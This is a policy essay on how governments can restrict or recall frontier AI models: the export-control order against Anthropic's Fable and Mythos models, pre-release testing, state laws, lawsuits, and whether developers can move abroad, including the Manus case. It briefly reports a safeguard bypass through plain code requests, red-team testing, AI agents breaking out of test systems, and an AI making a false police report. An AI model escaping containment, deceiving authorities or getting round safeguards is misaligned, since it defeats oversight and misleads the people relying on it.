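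Some observers suspected that a grudge was behind the June order against Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company tried to limit military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models that were about as good at hacking. Two weeks after the order, however, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although this was only a request.

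Anthropic's best argument is that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer knows how to make a model that nobody can ever trick. A regulator therefore has to judge how bad a bypass is. Anthropic later proposed four measures: how much ability the bypass adds to what existing tools offer, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first measure. It might look more serious on the third, because a plain request to fix some code takes little skill.

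Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in a statute, with clear rules and technical evidence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days before the letter came, and had asked for protection against political favouritism. A licensing law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so the company had commercial reasons to want one, but its complaint about the procedure is fair. The Food and Drug Administration kept writing to thalidomide's American manufacturer for more than a year about specific gaps in its evidence, while Anthropic had to guess what the government had found.

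### The letter and the law

The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally adds a new control by publishing a rule, often after inviting comments.

An "is informed" letter is much faster. BIS writes privately to one company to say that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, and the company can't go ahead until BIS grants the licence. BIS has often used such letters to stop companies from selling advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Nobody outside the government had seen it use one to cover every foreigner in the world, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to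 the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls that use unprecedented.

The order reached people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Suppose an Indian engineer on a temporary visa opens the weights of Heron, the imaginary model, in a San Francisco office. If the weights are controlled, the company has exported them to India under the rule. The rule doesn't apply to U.S. citizens or permanent residents.

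Commerce cited two provisions for its letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might end up with military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that a model so good at hacking could interest those services, but finds no precedent for applying the provision to every country at once. Applied that widely, it also covers people with no connection to those services, such as a nurse in Portugal.

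### Is using a model from abroad an export?

The answer depends on what the government is trying to control, and Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three possibilities.

| What the government controls | Whom this cuts off | How well it fits export law |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who can open the files | Well, since the weights are the technology itself |
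| Dangerous answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who manage to get them | Arguably, if an answer is information needed to make or use a controlled item |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Poorly, since users receive answers and never the model |

The June order was of the third kind. When someone in Lisbon types a question into Fable, Anthropic's computers process it and return text. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received neither the technology nor its source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology alone did not count as a release.

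Commerce could answer that a model differs from ordinary software because rivals can copy some of its ability by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, so it would have difficulty denying the risk.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers the distillation argument with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer produces from source code and that people can hardly read. With a lot of effort, an engineer can work back from object code to something like the source. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough to make something a controlled release. Distillation also seems a better reason to limit bulk use than to ban everyone, since a Canadian lawyer who asks Fable to check a contract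 isn't copying the model.

The second row of the table might have given Commerce a stronger case, since users receive the model's answers. But the letter named the two models, not any type of answer, and it didn't identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone make.

A bill in Congress would settle part of the dispute. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use a controlled item through a network connection (Congress Docket, *Remote Access Security Act*). The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Two Republican and two Democratic senators had already introduced their own version (US Senate, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The legislation was still pending when Anthropic got its letter.

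Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power, because the House wouldn't have needed to grant a power that already existed. That is suggestive, but courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress hasn't passed. Even if it passed, the bill wouldn't answer every objection to the June order, because Commerce would still have to show that Fable was a controlled item. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control for all models above some technical threshold, so that developers would know in advance when they needed a licence.

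In November BIS did restrict remote access to advanced chips. It now requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing to companies with Chinese headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau attached the condition to the hardware, which someone has to export, and so avoided much of the argument over whether remote use is itself an export.

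A court may never rule on the June order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that the model's answers were "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects. The department withdrew the controls a week later, leaving little for a judge to order. Anthropic didn't sue. HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating may get a company back into business faster than suing. That is probably true, but if every developer negotiates, nobody will find out whether the power is lawful, and the government can keep using it.

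### Testing before release

President Trump had set up the voluntary scheme for testing models before release only ten days before the letter. By late June officials had not published its procedures or said which models it would cover.

Anthropic let the government test Fable before launch. According to the company, American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards, and none found a method that worked across many kinds of attack. The government still recalled the model three days after its release.

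A licensing system might have served both sides better here. If officials had approved Fable after their tests, Anthropic could have relied on that decision, and the government would have had to explain what had changed to reverse it. If they had refused it, hundreds of millions of people would not have lost a model they had just started using. Under the voluntary scheme, a developer that cooperates and passes the tests gets no protection from a later order, except perhaps some goodwill.

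Officials again decided who could use a model first when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, this time without sending a letter. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports the request. OpenAI acted as if it had learned from the earlier case, agreeing to the limit and giving the government the partners' names. It called the limit a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a process that could be repeated for later models.

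### Powers below the federal government

American states can also act as home states, and California is the most important because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and normally to report a critical incident within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires reports within 72 hours but applies only from 2027.

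Neither law lets an official refuse a model. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Trump administration dislikes even the weaker laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI rules in court.

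On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Such an order would be much stronger than anything either law provides.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the AI agents that broke out of OpenAI's test systems in July and lists other cases, including a false report that an AI model made to the Philadelphia police. It also cites the companies' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. California's unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, so the plaintiffs don't need a statute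 on AI to sue.

Private plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. Under this law, they must have lost money or property. Californian courts have allowed some organisations to sue by showing that they diverted staff and funds to deal with the practice they were challenging, but the companies will certainly contest that argument. A judge may also be reluctant to halt an industry when Congress and the state legislature have considered the subject and chosen milder rules. The companies could appeal, and a higher court might suspend any order while it decided.

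If the plaintiffs did win, the order would go further than the Commerce letter. It would bind the companies, so it could stop them from training a model or using it in-house as well as selling it. But it wouldn't apply to developers the plaintiffs hadn't sued, whether in California or China.

Congress could replace all these improvised powers with a statute. Democrats won back control of Congress in the November elections, and Swenson reports that they stress the need to regulate AI. But a bill would need either the signature of a president who opposes robust regulation or enough votes to override a veto.

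### Why the shutdown worked

Anthropic could stop Fable because it had never published the weights. Publishing them would also have weakened the government's legal position, since the export regulations exempt software that a company has made widely available to the public.

The company also had strong reasons to obey. Its offices, most of its staff and its main investors are in the United States, and deliberately violating export controls can bring up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake and had respectable legal arguments against it, but it complied the same evening. A Chinese or French company with no American business could have ignored the order.

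A shutdown like this does far more against cross-border attacks than a refusal by a market state. When Country A refused Heron but the model stayed on sale elsewhere, the refusal prevented about 6 per cent of the attacks on A. If A, as Heron's home state, can make the developer switch the model off everywhere, no attacker can use it, so the benefit depends on what the attackers can use instead. Let r be the share of the attacks that would go ahead with other models. Then

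share of attacks prevented = 1 − r

If Heron can do things that no other model can, r might be 0.2, and the shutdown would prevent 80 per cent of the attacks. If several rivals are nearly as good, r might be 0.95, and the shutdown would prevent 5 per cent, about as little as A achieved by refusing alone.

Much of the argument over the Amazon report was about r. If Fable had become a cyber weapon that attackers couldn't get elsewhere, r was low and the order may have done more good than harm. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could do the same work, r was close to 1. Commerce could have sent OpenAI a similar letter, but it had no such power over Moonshot, or over anyone running an open-weight model of similar ability. Anthropic's tests suggest r was high for the flaws in the report, but nobody has published tests on harder targets.

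For two weeks, the order also cut off Anthropic's partners, who had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in important systems before criminals did. Anthropic's foreign engineers lost access too, just when the company had to repair the safeguards.

The order restricted only who could use the models. Users who had found vulnerabilities with Fable between 9 and 12 June still knew about them. American staff could legally have kept working with both models and used them to build the next one. A home state could also forbid that work, because the laboratory is within its borders, but the Commerce Department didn't try.

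The shutdown was worldwide partly because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in June. If it could have, it could have kept serving Americans and cut off only everyone else. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to consider whether they need such checks. Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect users' nationality, and since November it has been able to ask some users for identity documents.

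If a second order spared American customers, a hospital in Madrid would lose the model, but an attacker in Ohio, or a foreign one with a borrowed American account, could keep using it. The order might also last longer, because Washington would be under less pressure to withdraw it. In June, American businesses lost Fable along with everyone else, and the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

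## Could a frontier developer move abroad to escape its home state?

An American developer that expected more orders like the one Anthropic obeyed in June 2026 might try to leave the country before the next one. It would probably fail, according to *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Redwood thinks the president could use existing powers to stop a departure, and probably would.

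### What the company would have to take

Moving abroad frees a company from its home state only if it no longer needs anything there. Redwood Research lists chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including the model weights, as things a company might still need. If a company moved its head office to Paris but kept renting computing power from Amazon in Virginia, the US government could still order Amazon to stop serving it.

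Chips are the hardest asset to move abroad. Under US export regulations, sending a controlled item abroad is an export even if its owner stays the same, so a company could need a licence to ship its own chips to its own building in Toronto. The president can widen these controls without asking Congress. Smuggling wouldn't supply enough chips, because smugglers often move a few thousand at a time and a frontier developer would need millions.

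The government could also block the payments needed for a move. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law, lets the president freeze assets and forbid transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Almost any move abroad would involve such transactions, such as renting offices or signing contracts with foreigners. Banks, shipping firms and cloud providers that helped with a forbidden transaction would also be breaking the law.

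Employees can leave, though hundreds of them could not leave secretly. The company might then abandon its American assets and start again with its staff and whatever they remembered. Redwood thinks the company would lose its competitive position by doing this unless it was already far ahead. It would need new chips from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software, and a bank willing to risk its business in the United States. It would also have to replace its American investors. In 2025 venture capitalists put roughly six times as much money into American companies as into European ones.

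### How secure are the legal powers?

IEEPA has limits that could help a departing company in court. The president must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. An American company's decision to move is a domestic event, so the government would have to argue that the threat lies in what a foreign state could do with the technology. Courts rarely second-guess presidents on such questions, so this argument would probably succeed.

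IEEPA also exempts the exchange of "informational materials", which is partly why federal judges stopped the first Trump administration from using it to ban TikTok in 2020. A developer could claim that model weights are informational materials, but it is unclear whether a court would agree, and the exemption doesn't cover some material that export law already restricts.

The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, but the ruling helps a departing company less than it might seem to. Redwood points out that tariffs are taxes, whereas the government would be forbidding the move. IEEPA expressly allows the president to block and prohibit transactions.

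Redwood's claim that moving the intellectual property would be illegal is weaker. The United States has no standing export control on most model weights. The Biden administration wrote one for the strongest closed models, but its successor dropped the rule in May 2025. A developer might therefore break no law by copying its weights to a subsidiary in London. The Commerce Department could restrict later transfers by letter, as it did for two Anthropic models in June.

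Stopping the staff from leaving would be harder, because a democracy can't ordinarily forbid its citizens to take jobs abroad. It can, however, restrict the work they do there. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence, and some American engineers at Chinese firms stopped work. The government could try a similar rule for Americans working at an AI developer that had moved abroad, though using it against a company in Canada or France would cause a much bigger dispute.

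Even a company with a good legal case would have to stay in business until it won. If the government froze its accounts, it couldn't pay its engineers or its cloud bills, and a rival would hire the engineers within weeks. A government that can delay a move for a few months can probably stop it.

### Would Washington use them?

One objection is that the US government may not fight very hard to stop one company from leaving, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China and has encouraged American companies to build data centres in the Gulf.

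Redwood answers that chip exports earn money for American firms, while a developer's departure would move its profits abroad and give the country little in return. The government can also halt chip exports if it changes its mind, but it would struggle to bring back a company that had left. Both points seem right. The June order is further evidence, since an administration that disliked AI regulation was willing to cut off a popular product over one bypass.

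Redwood expects the US government to object even to a move to an allied country, because the American armed forces use frontier models and the ally would gain influence over the supplier. The US government could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders or denying the company particular American services. It has pressured allies before, for example by using sanctions to make European firms cut their business with Iran.

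The company would also have trouble finding a country that has enough computing power and can ignore Washington. China has the computing industry, but its government can also veto models, and few American engineers would move there. The Gulf states have money and energy but depend on American chips. Europe has plenty of engineers, but its AI Act would still apply, and most of its cloud services are American.

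### Leaving a little at a time

A developer could move more quietly by putting its new data centres abroad and leaving the old ones where they are. Suppose Heron's developer doubles its computing capacity every year and installs every additional chip outside the United States, without exporting any it already has. Half of its capacity would be at home after one year, a quarter after two, and an eighth after three.

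This is the best reply to Redwood Research, whose argument depends partly on where the chips are now. Redwood notes that Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, but it found no good estimates of where each frontier developer does its computing.

Gradual relocation still depends on new chips, and the United States can attach conditions to those, as it did in November to limit Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. The Biden administration also wrote a rule, since rescinded, requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States. Under that rule, Heron's developer would have had to match every chip in Norway with one at home.

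A half-finished move could even leave the developer worse off, because several governments could each do it serious harm. If its headquarters were in Dublin, most of its engineers in California and most of its chips in Abu Dhabi, Ireland could fine it, the United States could restrict its engineers, and the United Arab Emirates could switch off the power. The developer would escape American control only once the move was complete, and officials would have years to notice.

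### What stays put, and for how long

The obsolescing bargain can bind the owner of a nuclear plant for sixty years. An AI developer also sinks money into one place, but it has to keep reinvesting, and it can reconsider which country to invest in each time it orders new chips.

| Part of the company | What keeps it in the home state | How long the hold lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings and power supply | The site and the grid | Decades |
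| Chips | Export controls, and cloud companies that own them | About five or six years, until they wear out or go out of date |
| Staff | Families, visas, colleagues, shares in the company | Until enough of them agree to go |
| Money | Home banks and investors | As long as the company needs them |
| Weights | Secrecy and sometimes export law | Months, before better models replace them |

A frontier developer often doesn't own its data-centre buildings, the most durable part of its infrastructure. If Microsoft has built the data centre, the developer can leave when its contract ends, and Microsoft has to find another tenant. Control over the buildings may therefore give a state leverage over their owner but not over the developer.

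A company that moved abroad with only its model weights would own a product that immediately began to lose value, because open models would catch up within months. To stay ahead, the company would have to train a successor, which would require chips like those it left behind.

Cheaper training weakens this hold for some companies. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 2,048 Nvidia chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at rental prices. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, which probably cost much more. Still, many countries could host a cluster of 2,048 chips.

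When training gets cheaper, the leading developers spend the savings on more experiments and larger models, and they also need chips to serve their customers. Cheaper training therefore makes it easier to move abroad for a developer content to stay a year behind the frontier, which could train almost anywhere. It doesn't make it easier to move and keep the lead, because that still takes as much computing power as a developer can get.

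### What happened after earlier threats

In May 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then a draft. Two days later Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had no plans to leave. It opened an office in Dublin that year and later opened others on the continent. The company was also lobbying to soften the draft, and the final Act gave general-purpose models their own duties instead of treating them all as high-risk. The threat may have helped, but many other companies and several governments wanted the same change.

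This was a threat to leave a market, which is easy to carry out. OpenAI had already cut off access for users in Italy overnight. Leaving its home state would have been harder.

In 2025, OpenAI warned that strict rules would drive AI development elsewhere while it was asking the federal government to shield developers from state laws. The House of Representatives voted that May for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. California and New York then passed their frontier AI laws, and no leading developer left the country.

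*Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further and argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. But much of the research it cites is about environmental rules, and manufacturers have different reasons to stay than software companies do. The record so far fits a simpler explanation, that the rules cost frontier developers far less than moving would.

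Threats to leave California are more believable than threats to leave the country, because a company that moves to Texas keeps its chips, banks and American staff. Elon Musk moved Tesla's headquarters there in 2021 and later announced that SpaceX and X would follow. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's plan to become a more conventional business. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave. The following month the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let the restructuring proceed and said the company had committed to staying in California.

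As California's attorney general, Bonta oversees the California assets of the charity that OpenAI grew out of, so his power over the company did not depend on where its engineers worked. OpenAI needed his consent to restructure, which let him ask for the promise when the company was most willing to make it.

### Manus leaves China

The Chinese start-up Manus moved abroad, and its case shows that a determined home state can still intervene after a company leaves. Manus makes AI agents that can write software or research a market with little human help. It began in Wuhan and Beijing and became famous in March 2025. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

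In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop offering its services in China. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reports that the parent company and most of the employees were already in Singapore.

China's commerce ministry opened an inquiry in January. In March the country's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). On 27 April the agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw from it, although the deal had closed four months earlier. The one-sentence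 order gave no reasons.

The agency acted under China's rules for reviewing foreign investment on national security grounds, which have been in force since 2021. O'Melveny notes that this was the first time China had used them to undo a completed deal. Officials might have used export controls to punish an unlicensed transfer of technology, but not to reverse a change of ownership. The order also referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which made it easier to ignore the Singaporean parent.

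Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, describes this as putting substance over form. Chinese regulators look at where a company developed its technology, where its key people and data came from, and how much of the business is still linked to China. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks trying to avoid Chinese rules by moving may itself have counted against the deal. The agency hasn't confirmed any of this, so Zhou's account of its motives is an informed guess. A Fudan University institute called the manoeuvre "bath-style" expansion abroad, meaning that the company had tried to wash off its origins (荣).

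China had leverage over both sides of the deal. The founders were in Beijing, and Meta earned about a tenth of its 2024 revenue from advertisers based in China, even though China blocks Facebook. Meta insisted that the purchase had been lawful but complied. From the beginning of June it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026).

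TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that Manus has since become independent again under its original founders. On 8 October its parent announced that it had raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent. The company had been considering a joint venture incorporated in China that could lead to a Hong Kong listing, though not before 2027 (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026)).

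China therefore reversed the sale, but it has not reversed the move to Singapore so far. It couldn't undo everything Meta's engineers had learned during the months the two companies worked together. It also didn't try to stop the product. By June, Manus's sales were running at about $500 million a year, five times the rate when Meta bought it.

Manus is also unrepresentative of frontier developers. It built its agents largely on other companies' models, so it needed few chips and could move in a summer. Larger Chinese developers would leave much more behind, which makes the outcome more discouraging for them. If DeepSeek tried to move, its founder would have to expect the same summons.

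Beijing has since extended official supervision to the whole life of an overseas investment, under regulations that took effect on 1 July 2026. Lim and Loo (2026) report in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* that founders who still want to reach foreign customers through Singapore seem mostly unworried, but a lawyer they interviewed expects AI companies to seek more approvals because the limits are unclear. The export controls proposed in October would also cover changes in a company's control that involve foreign parties.

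### Small developers and mid-sized states

Most countries with AI developers lack the leverage of the United States or China. They can't cut off the supply of chips, their banks don't dominate world finance, and most would need a criminal case to stop a founder from leaving.

Home governments can usually block a sale. Britain's National Security and Investment Act covers AI companies and lets ministers undo completed deals. In 2022 they used it to order Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell most of its stake in a Welsh factory. That factory could not easily be moved abroad, but if the founders of a London start-up resign, move to San Francisco and hire their old colleagues, there may be no sale for ministers to block.

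Engineers already move in this way without pressure from regulators. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral, and the United States didn't try to stop them. Redwood replies that people alone can't carry a company's lead abroad, because they leave the weights, money and chips behind. That is a good answer for OpenAI, but it is much less reassuring for a country whose developer has two hundred staff, rents its computing and has most of its investors in California.

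Suppose such a developer is based in Country C and makes $150 million a year, and C refuses a new model that would have added $100 million a year. Moving 200 people at $250,000 each costs $50 million, and four months of disruption costs another $50 million, so the company recovers the cost in a year. Now suppose Heron's developer, which makes $12 billion a year in profit, would lose $4 billion a year from a refusal at home and a full year's profit from leaving. It would need three years to recover the cost of moving, and by then it would have replaced Heron several times, so it shouldn't leave even though it has more to gain than the smaller company.

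The small developer could also move to the United States, which has the chips and investors it needs and no licensing law for frontier models. C would then be only a market state, and a fairly small one. By refusing, C would have kept the model from its own residents for a while and lost the company.

C could make leaving more expensive in advance. It could offer public computing or research grants that the company must repay if it moves its training abroad, or buy the company's products for its ministries. It could also agree on a common test for dangerous models with the countries where the developer would most likely go. A common test would do more than any exit rule, but it would have to include the United States, the most likely destination for nearly every small developer.
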